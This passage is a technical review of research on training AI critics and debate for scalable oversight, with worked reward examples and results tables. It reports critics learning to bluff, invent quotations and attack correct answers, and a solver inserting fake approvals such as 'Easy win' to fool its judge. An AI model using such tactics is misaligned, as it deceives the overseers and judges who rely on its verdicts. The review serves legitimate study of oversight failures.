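The verdicts showed the same pattern. Under each reward, the critic became more accurate on either right answers or wrong ones, and less accurate on the other kind. This can happen without the critic learning anything about the answers. If it says "wrong" less often, it will judge more of the right answers correctly and fewer of the wrong ones, and saying "wrong" more often has the opposite effect. To help an overseer, the critic would have to improve on both kinds.

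The correction reward can favor an aggressive critic even over one whose verdicts are perfect. The table uses the earlier solver that is right 60% of the time. The last row assumes that a harsher tone raises the solver's repair rate from 30% to 32% and changes nothing else.

| Critic | Correct after revision | Average correction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts | 72.0% | 0.240 |
| Always says "wrong" | 69.0% | 0.234 |
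| Always says "wrong", more harshly | 69.8% | 0.242 |

The accurate critic earns 0.12 from repairs and 0.12 from the right answers that the solver keeps, which count for 0.2 each. The harsh critic earns 0.128 from repairs and 0.114 from kept answers. Its total is higher, 0.242 against 0.24, although it leaves fewer answers correct and its verdicts carry no information. Its small gain from repairs outweighs its loss from kept answers because kept answers count for so little.

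### Rewarding the verdict as well

*Critique-RL*'s remedy is to train the verdict before the advice. The verdict stage uses the verdict reward alone. The revision stage then adds the revision reward without dropping the verdict reward. If *v* is the critic's verdict, written as 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the critic now maximizes the average of

$$R(y') + \beta_1\,\mathbb{1}[v = R(y)] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

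The middle term adds β₁ to the reward for a correct verdict. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the critic, here the one from the end of the verdict stage.

The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another. In the 60% example, the verdict term raises the critic's threshold for saying "wrong" from 14% to 33% if β₁ is 0.2 and to 44% if it is 0.9. With either value, an overseer could rely on the verdict more safely.

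The table shows the main results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of two models. MATH contains competition problems and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions. The third row shows results for the method of Xie and colleagues, which uses only the revision reward.

| Critic | MATH: revised answers | MATH: verdicts | GSM8K: revised answers | GSM8K: verdicts | AQuA: revised answers | AQuA: verdicts |
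|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| Supervised training only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Revision reward only | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Verdict stage, then both rewards | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

The revision reward improved the critic's verdicts by three or four points over supervised training. Rewarding the verdicts directly improved them by much more and also led to better revisions on all three tests.

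Still, the accuracy of revised answers can be a very poor guide to the accuracy of a critic's verdicts. *Critique-RL* also paired its critics with a stronger reasoning model on TheoremQA, a set of questions from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. That model alone got 21.63% right. With a critic trained only on the revision reward, it got 29.00% right after revising, but the critic's verdicts were correct only 21.25% of the time, about as often as if it had approved every answer.

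With the two-stage critic, verdict accuracy more than doubled, to 51.13%, but the share of correct revisions rose only to 30.38%. That accuracy was still well below the 78% a critic could get by rejecting everything. An overseer who saw only the solver's improvement would not know how little to trust either critic's verdicts.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed the two verdict terms from the smaller model's revision stage. On MATH, verdict accuracy was 78.7% after the verdict stage. The full revision stage raised it to 82.8%, but without the verdict terms it fell to 77.7%. On AQuA, it rose from 68.2% to 69.9% with the terms and fell to 61.6% without them. The revision reward alone thus left the critic's verdict accuracy roughly unchanged on MATH and lowered it on AQuA. The accuracy of the revised answers fell less, from 48.6% to 47.3% on MATH.

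Once the reward included the verdict terms, the choice among the three revision-based rewards mattered much less. Verdict accuracy on MATH was still 82.0% with the correction reward in the revision stage. Rewarding verdicts directly seems to remove most of the incentive to object indiscriminately.

### The same idea on web pages

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-stage idea to web pages that must meet a list of requirements. One model writes the page, critiques it from the source code alone, and revises it. Software then operates the page in a browser to test which requirements it meets.

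The verdict reward is the share of failed requirements that the critic marks as failed, plus the share of satisfied requirements that it marks as satisfied, minus 1. A critic that marks every requirement as failed scores 0, as does one that marks every requirement as satisfied. When most requirements fail, plain accuracy would favor a critic that marks everything as failed.

| Critic's reward | WebRise: first draft | WebRise: revised page | WebGen-Bench: first draft | WebGen-Bench: revised page |
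|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Revision only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Verdict first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Starting with verdicts gave the best finished pages on both benchmarks, but the model was learning to write pages as well as critique them, and much of its lead was already present in the first draft. Revision improved the drafts more when the model was trained with the revision reward alone, by 3.7 points compared with 2.4 on WebRise and by 11.9 compared with 4.7 on WebGen-Bench. This makes it hard to credit the critiques for the better pages. It doesn't show that the revision reward produced better critiques, because poor drafts leave more to repair.

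### A penalty for spoiled answers

*ReCrit* separately penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one, though it trains the solver instead of the critic. The solver answers a science question, receives a stock comment that challenges, questions or supports its answer, and then answers again. Its reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, -0.1 for staying wrong, and -1 for abandoning a right answer.

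A final score combines the effects of repaired and spoiled answers, so it can hide how many answers the solver spoiled. When the solver earned a reward only for its final answer, it repaired 3.89% of answers and spoiled 3.72%, a net gain of 0.17 points. Rewarding the four outcomes separately raised repairs to 7.54% and lowered spoiled answers to 3.33%, a net gain of 4.21 points. Adjusting the reward amounts reduced spoiled answers further, to 2.17%.

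A critic could earn the same amounts for the changes it causes. With the solver that is right 60% of the time, the critic would then say "wrong" when it put the chance of an error above about 20%, compared with 14% under a plain revision reward. The penalty would discourage careless objections, but it wouldn't make the critic's verdicts as dependable as a direct reward for verdicts could.

### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

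A critic's verdicts can become more accurate without its reasons improving. *RefCritic* began by training critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques of mathematical solutions, all with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, this raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the solver barely benefited, getting 14.4% right without a critique, 14.5% with the untrained critic and 15.0% with the trained one.

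When the researchers read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed or superficial reasoning. The critics also gave vague suggestions, or pointed to an error and then only restated what the problem required. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but these flaws are consistent with the tiny improvement in the solver's answers.

The researchers then trained the critics with reinforcement learning on the sum of two rewards. If the solver writes *m* revisions after a critique, the critic earns

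$$\mathbb{1}[v = R(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[v = R(y) = 0]\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(y'_i)$$

The second part of the reward is the share of correct revisions, but the critic earns it only if the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. It therefore gets no revision credit for approving a wrong answer that the solver happens to fix, or for objecting to a right answer that the solver keeps. In the 60% example with λ = 1, the critic's threshold for saying "wrong" is about 43%, fairly close to the 50% threshold under a pure verdict reward.

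To save computation, the researchers set λ to 0 for the first 600 training steps, so the critic trained only on verdicts. They then trained it for another 300 steps, either on verdicts alone or with the revision reward added. On the 2025 AIME, the solver's success rate after revision was 19.6% with verdicts alone and 21.2% with the revision reward. On a larger set of Olympiad problems, the rates were 53.6% and 55.7%. The revision reward helped, but most of the improvement over the imitation-trained critic came from rewarding verdicts. Rewarding verdicts may improve revisions because the critic has to find the actual mistake to judge a hard solution correctly, and the solver can then use what it found.

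ProcessBench tests this more directly by requiring the critic to find the first faulty step in a mathematical solution. The score combines accuracy at locating errors in wrong solutions and at recognizing correct ones. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 49.7 across four sets of problems before critic training and 68.0 after it. A critic based on a stronger reasoning model improved from 68.8 to 77.1. Neither critic received labels for individual steps, but after training both beat several systems that had.

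The published scores don't separate the contributions of the two rewards, so it isn't clear how much the revision reward helped. Another model also had to read each critique and extract the step the critic considered wrong.

A critique can find the faulty step and still explain the fault incorrectly. Critique B of the `gcd` program suggested a change to the right line but misdescribed when the program fails. An overseer would also have much more to read, because the critiques grew longer during training. The Qwen-based critic's average critique grew from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,500, and the other critic's from about 3,000 to 8,000.

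*Critique-RL* includes a rough check on the quality of the critiques. The researchers had GPT-4o grade 600 critiques against reference solutions. All 600 had led the solver from a wrong answer to a correct one. GPT-4o judged 93.3% to be of high quality and 96.2% to contain the correct verdict. The other 3.8%, about 23 critiques, led to a correct answer without a correct verdict.

These figures are encouraging for true objections that led to a correct revision. But the sample leaves out every critique that didn't lead to one, as well as false objections to right answers, and those are the cases where an overseer would most need protection from bad reasons.

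### When the critique did not cause the improvement

Jin and colleagues kept only the critiques that also passed their relevance check, which was meant to exclude those that had nothing to do with the improvement. They used these critiques to train the solver, not the critic. The solver learned to answer without the critique as it would have answered with it.

At its best, this training raised the solver's average accuracy on a test of instruction following from 61.60% to 68.74%. On a small set of science questions, accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the end of training. The experiments include no run without the relevance check, so we can't tell how much it contributed. A critique can also be relevant and useful for revision and still give a false reason.

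Another of their results suggests that a critique of one answer can help correct many others. For each hard science question, the researchers picked a critique that had led the solver to correct a wrong answer and attached it to all sixteen of the solver's answers to that question. The solver then got at least one revision right on 92.42% of questions, compared with 90.40% when each answer came with its own critique. Picking the critique required knowing the correct answers, so no one could use this method on new questions. The shared critique may have helped because it pointed out something about the question.

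*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tested critiques taken from a different task. On a set of writing tasks, it kept the first drafts and the solver fixed and changed only the feedback. A model scored the drafts and revisions out of 100.

| Feedback before the revision | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different task | +0.55 |
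| The same critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the apparent benefit of a good critique came from letting the solver try again. A generic critique added almost nothing beyond the retry, and a critique of a different task did slightly worse than no critique. So the content of the critique mattered, as it did in the science questions.

The critic in the last two rows was trained with the reward based on the draft, critique and revision together. Training a critic only on whether the revision was better led to an improvement of 2.11 points, and training one only on ratings of the critique led to an improvement of 1.90. The combined reward seems to have helped even when the goal was just a better text.

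*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts with text and images. The critic earns one reward for scoring correct answers high and wrong ones low, and another when its feedback leads a fixed solver to a verifiable correction. Feedback without an observable improvement counts as neutral. This discourages comments that never help, but a generic comment can still earn the second reward if the solver happens to correct itself after reading it.

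### No reward for false persuasion

A critic trained on a revision reward has little to gain from persuading the solver of a false answer, because the revised answer should then fail the check. This is an advantage over a conviction reward.

This protection depends on how accurate the check is. A wrong program that passes all its tests earns the full reward, as does the critique that led to it. Xie and colleagues removed problems with malformed tests from their training data, but even well-formed tests can miss a bug. On writing tasks, a model compares the texts and could pick a revision that only looks better.

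The clearest failures in these experiments were critics that objected too much or too little. False reasons could cause problems that are harder to notice, because a solver can often succeed despite them.

Xie and colleagues and *Critique-RL* both present their results as progress on scalable oversight. Xie and colleagues point out that a critic trained with a weaker solver helped GPT-4o, and *Critique-RL* points out that trained critics helped on unfamiliar tasks. Those results show that a critic can improve answers from a model stronger than itself. But in both cases the critiques went to a solver that could draw on its own knowledge, ignore a bad explanation, or start again, which an overseer who has to accept or reject the original answer can't do.

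In one of the evaluations, reported in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, three students compared pairs of texts for 50 writing prompts without knowing which method had produced each text. In 42 cases, they preferred the text from the solver trained with the new critic's help to the original solver's text. Because the students judged finished texts, their choices don't show whether the critiques would have helped them find flaws in a draft.

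## Experiments that reward the critic for convincing a judge

Debate training rewards a critic for winning an argument. A solver answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. The judge is usually a weaker model that stays fixed during training. If a share *r* of the judge's votes goes to the solver, the solver receives a reward of *r* and the critic receives 1 − *r*, so each gains what the other loses. Because the critic's reward is a conviction reward, developers can use the method without an answer key.

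In an early experiment of this kind, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but there was no such gain when a single model argued unopposed. The trained debaters quoted more of the story, but their rebuttals seemed to have little effect on the judge's decisions.

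In the newer experiments the solver chooses its own answer, and the main question is whether its answers get better.

### A better solver and a worse judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares its results with a concurrent experiment on the MATH set of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B was both solver and critic on the harder problems in the set, and Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and weaker model, was the judge. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke once, after the solver. In the other, the solver replied to the critique and the critic spoke last. For comparison, the researchers trained solvers without a critic, rewarding them either for convincing the judge or for giving the right answer.

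The solver's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate produced a more accurate solver than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on the right answers. But in the four-turn debate, the judge's decisions became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same decline was slower and less severe when the researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge.

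The ranking of the methods is tentative, because the results come from one random seed and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the solver without a critic. The judge's decline is easier to trust, because the transcripts show how it happened.

The critic learned to attack every answer in harsh, general terms, for example by calling a solution "not sufficient as a proof". In the four-turn debate, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then declare it incorrect in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, was never rewarded for honesty, and spoke last.

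A solver can improve while its judge gets worse. The solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, and that difference can persist even when the judge becomes much less accurate. Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time, and the critic's attacks change the judge as follows.

| Judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Gain from being right | Judge's decisions that are correct |
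|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 84% |
| Late in training | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 43% |

The late judge is wrong more often than it is right, and an overseer who relied on it would discard most of the right answers. But a right answer is still six times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the solver does better by being right. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, also argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. The solver stops learning from the judge when right and wrong answers are equally likely to win, as when the judge rejects everything.

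### Debate training on harder problems

Kenton and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used more capable models and problems similar to the AIME's. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, using the same weights with different prompts. The fixed judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The solver and critic could reason privately before writing, and the judge voted eight times on each answer.

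The judge model solved about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained the solver on them directly.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its decisions with the truth:

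$$\frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* counts the right answers that the judge accepted, *b* the right ones it rejected, *c* the wrong ones it accepted and *d* the wrong ones it rejected. The result is 1 if every decision is correct and about 0 if the decisions are unrelated to the truth. It falls if either the solver or the critic fools the judge, as in this invented example with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

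| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Solver's average reward | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| After the solver learns to fool it | 74 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| After the critic learns to fool it | 45 | 24 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Training without a critic followed the pattern of the middle row. The solver's reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to add comments that approved its own answer, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

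One of these solutions was for a problem where a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was already typed. It answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always waiting on top of the pile. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The solver also wrote "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

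With a critic in training, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak.

| What the solver trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| The right answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues put the probability that it is real at 99.87%. They note that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability is more useful in practice, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop a method that loses its gains.

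The judge remained reliable here but not in the MATH experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the difficulty of the problems probably matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the MATH problems before debate training, and a critic can win against a correct answer only by raising a false objection. On harder problems, more of the critic's wins can come from pointing out real errors. If difficulty does matter, the critic's incentive to raise false objections should grow as the solver improves. Even in DeepMind's experiment, about three quarters of the answers that the critic saw late in training were correct.

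### True objections and bluffs

Theory predicts that a critic facing a judge who checks its claims will name real flaws in wrong answers but still attack right ones. Two critiques from the later stages of DeepMind's training fit this prediction well.

In the first, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of a product of two sums. It worked out a lower bound for one of the sums and assumed the sum could reach it. The critic correctly pointed out that at this bound a certain cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three positive ones. The error would have been easy to miss because the solver's answer, about 15.86, was close to the real minimum of about 15.97. The judge checked the critic's claim and rejected the answer.

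In the second, the solver had correctly found both values for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero, but the solver had handled that case correctly. The judge worked through the algebra and sided with the solver.

Both critiques report a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from the critic's prompt. They are about equally specific and confident, so a reader could tell the true one from the false one only by doing the mathematics.

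The critic's prompt, by contrast, described it as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and described misleading the judge as a failure. Early in training the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but by late in training it rarely did. Another version instructed the critic to give the strongest evidence against the answer and not to say that a solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues found that critics ended up behaving the same way under both prompts.

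The rewards explain why. If the critic concedes and all eight votes go to the solver, the critic earns 0. If it raises a quibble about the problem's wording and wins a single vote, it earns 0.125. Such quibbles rarely won a majority, but a failed one still earned at least as much as an honest concession.

Rewards can also override a dishonest prompt. The researchers told some solvers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. At first the solvers obeyed, and one wrote in its visible solution that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, they stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, probably because a correct solution was the easier way to convince the judge.

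### The cost of a word limit

The results so far come from critics with a length limit. In preliminary experiments without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, apparently because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. We would expect this if the judge rejected nearly every answer, since the solver would then earn little more for right answers than for wrong ones.

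The researchers therefore penalized critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits kept the judge's decisions stable and led to similar peak accuracy. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate.

The word limit also restricts true objections. A hundred words were enough to say that a cubic equation had too few roots, but they may not be enough to explain a subtle error in a long argument to a judge who couldn't have found it alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and say that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without restrictions on the players. A word limit makes hacking harder but doesn't remove the incentive. It is unclear what limit would suit a stronger critic, which might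 need fewer words to mislead the same judge.

The issue returned in another experiment, where the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solver's answer or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes.

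Invented quotations easily swayed this judge, even though it had the answer and only had to look for the quoted words in it. Such lies should be the easiest kind to catch, so it isn't enough that a reader could check a critique. A hurried human overseer might not do much better than this judge.

The weakened judge's correlation with the truth held up best when the solver could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst without a critic. The rebuttal also brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had reached with the full-strength judge. The solver wrote its rebuttals in capitals and made accusations against the critic, but the judge went back to looking at mathematical details.

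In the MATH experiment, the critic spoke last in the longer debate and attacked a solution it had just approved. In DeepMind's debates, the solver spoke last. The models and problems also differed, but an extra turn probably helps the judge more when it lets a debater answer an accusation.

### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that stayed fixed while the solver trained. These did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude that training the critic along with the solver is essential.

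Arcadia Alignment got a different result without training any model. For each of 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, the group collected 50 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each answer. It then calculated what would happen if the solver picked the answer most likely to convince the judge and the critic picked the critique that most lowered the judge's belief in that answer. Adding an ordinary critic generally made the answers more accurate, but picking the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

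The two findings may be compatible. A solver that can only choose among a few dozen answers has little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a solver in training can discover it and exploit it on every question. Preventing that may require a critic that keeps learning. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that optimizing the critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit an ordinary critic. Its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit even in these tests.

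The group's examples show what kind of critique convinces a judge. In one task, a program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a network with several arms. The program used a formula that happened to fit the example in the task. In one critique, the critic tried the formula on small networks, wrongly concluded that it fit those too, and insisted that it must fail elsewhere. After reading this, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right.

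A more persuasive critique used a network with two arms of length one. It gave the correct average as 4 steps, while the formula gives 6. The judge's belief in the program fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this network. But the correct average is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other.

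This critique reaches the correct verdict and names an input on which the program fails, but it misstates what the program should return. A conviction reward would still give it full reward. An overseer who trusted it would rightly reject the program, but might then change the formula so that it wrongly returned 4.

The group found that picking persuasive critiques helped on programming questions where the critic could work out a numerical counterexample. On one question where even the best critiques couldn't give one, picking persuasive critiques made the solver's answers less accurate. The most convincing critique tends to contain evidence when the critic can produce it, but otherwise critiques can only be picked for their tone and plausibility.

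### Knowing the truth and getting it across

A critic might attack right answers because it cannot tell them from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues investigated this in a side experiment where they fixed the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the right answers. One critic received a verdict reward for correctly classifying each answer as right or wrong. Another received a judge-accuracy reward when the judge reached the correct decision after reading its critique.

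The first critic learned to classify answers reasonably well, including on new problems. The model could therefore tell many right answers from wrong ones, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of the bluffing in the debates. The second critic improved only slowly. It apparently struggled to get the judge to accept the truth, even though the same starting model could learn to recognize it.

Unlike a critic in a debate, the second critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones, so it couldn't succeed by always objecting. The researchers suggest that the judge's first impression may have been too hard to change, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The cause remains uncertain because they did not examine the critiques and the rewards in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

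This result is discouraging for scalable oversight. The judge-accuracy reward is closer than the others to what an overseer wants from a critic, yet the critic learned slowly even with known answers to train on. We can't tell from this experiment whether a human reader would be easier or harder to convince of the truth than this judge.

### May the critic lie?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that a lying critic is acceptable, and is still "the correct operation of the debate protocol", because after training they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic's job is to challenge that answer as hard as possible, like a lawyer who argues a client's case regardless of guilt or innocence.

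Yet they call the content of the critiques "perhaps the most pressing limitation" of their work. They found that the critiques identified real mistakes but also contained capitals, bold type and demands that the judge reject the answer because of some "irrefutable flaw". They worry that the restrictions needed to curb this behavior might also hide real objections from the judge.

The researchers who ran the MATH experiment also expect developers to use only the solver's answer, and they grant that a dishonest critic may be tolerable if nothing else matters. But they think the critic's hacking of the judge may be their most important observation, because they hope to use debate to train AI systems that do safety research and would like those systems to be honest.

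Whether it is acceptable for the critic to lie depends on how its text is used. If developers discard the critic after training, what matters is whether the solver's answers improve, and there is decent evidence that they can improve even when the critic lies a good deal. They did in the MATH experiment. In one of DeepMind's experiments, the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge's decisions got worse, but the solver's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

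The lies are harmless only while the judge favors right answers over wrong ones. Without word limits, the judge no longer favored right answers reliably enough, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. On a task with no answer key, developers might not notice such a collapse. They could include some problems with known answers and check the judge's decisions on them, but this works only if the judge makes similar mistakes on the other problems.

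Rewarding the critic for bluffing may also affect the solver, though neither experiment tested this. At DeepMind the solver and the critic were the same network, so the model that developers would release has also been rewarded for inventing flaws and for refusing to admit that an answer is right. Discarding the critic's text does not remove what the network learned by writing it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they use debate mainly to avoid rewarding bad behavior that could spread to other situations, and rewarding a critic for bluffing seems to carry the same kind of risk. Training the solver and the critic as separate networks would reduce this risk but double the memory needed.

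The argument that only the solver's answer matters doesn't apply to a critic whose text people will read. An overseer has to judge a particular answer and can't infer from the solver's average accuracy whether a particular objection is true. The MATH experiment's critic would be a bad adviser, even though it helped train a better solver.

How much an objection tells the overseer depends on how often the critic stays silent. Suppose 25% of answers are wrong.

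| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Chance that an answer is wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often concedes | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Rarely concedes | 98% | 95% | 26% |

These numbers are invented, but debate training moved DeepMind's critic toward the second row. In that row, the overseer learns almost nothing from the mere fact that the critic objected, and about three in four objections are to correct answers. An overseer with the time and skill to check an objection can still benefit from its content, as with the claim about the cubic equation, but a complaint that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof" gives them nothing to check.

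The same critic can also end up serving both uses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers who distrust a model could train it for debate and then sometimes run the full debate while the model is in use, to catch undesirable behavior. They also expect people to audit the results of training. In both cases, a person or a judge would rely on what a critic wrote after it had learned to object to nearly everything. A critic trained on the assumption that nobody would read its output is a poor choice for this, unless developers retrain it first or test how its readers decide.

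Changes to the rules might produce a more honest critic. The paper on the MATH experiment proposes a large penalty when the solver can show that a critique is unfounded, or final statements that both sides make at the same time. The penalty would deter bluffs only if the judge caught enough of them, and the weak judge in that experiment was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried letting debates end in a draw, which might have made it easier to concede, but the results were no better than without a critic.

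Rules that favor honesty in theory may also fail to produce it in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested a form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into parts and a second model estimates how likely each part is to be true. Under the theory's assumptions, a dishonest first model should lose. In training, the models settled on strategies that exploited the second model's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Both had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models in the other experiments, so the failure may be weak evidence about stronger models.

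## Tests of whether a critique helps a weaker judge

Critics trained to win debates learn to object to nearly everything, so they reveal little about what a judge could gain from a critic that tries to be right. In several experiments, researchers avoid this problem by prompting an existing model to act as the critic instead of training one. They then measure whether a weaker model judges answers more accurately after reading the critique.

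*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), an early test of this kind, found that debate helped the judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, debate helped on some tasks and not on others. An overseer reviewing a program can usually see the whole answer too, but can't easily tell whether it works.

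### Eight pairings of critic and judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tried to find out what determines whether debate helps. In each test, a strong model wrote an answer, a copy of the same model acted as the critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and was warned in its prompt that it would lose if it objected to an answer the judge found correct. One commenter called this setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than a real debate.

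The tasks were programming problems, ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles and, in a June 2026 update, olympiad mathematics. In an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge was sometimes much weaker than the model it judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

The main baseline was "consultancy", in which the solver alone defends its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is often in this situation. In another baseline, the judge saw only the answer.

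The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for right answers with one for wrong answers, as Xie and colleagues did for their critic's verdicts. For wrong answers, let *c* be the number that the judge rejects, *m* the number that it accepts, and *f* the number of right answers that it rejects by mistake. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + m + f}$$

If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 37.8%, because its F1 is 75.6% on right answers and 0 on wrong ones.

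The table gives the newest macro-F1 scores, in percent. A full debate includes the critique and later replies from both sides.

| Task | Critic / judge | Answer only | With solver's defense | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
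| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat the solver's defense in five of the eight pairings. The gain was 14 to 16 points in four of them, including the three successful pairings from the original code and logic tests. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, it was about 6 points. The other three pairings showed no significant gain.

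The comparison with the answer alone is less favorable. On mathematics, showing judges the solver's defense of its answer lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed that loss, and the judge did just as well with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, a single critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four pairings and changed it by less than 2.5 points in the other four.

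The mathematics results are also harder to interpret. The answer key covers only the final answer, and Elasky and colleagues noticed in pilot debates that solvers often reached the right number through illogical steps. A judge who rejected such an answer because of a valid objection to one of its steps would count as wrong.

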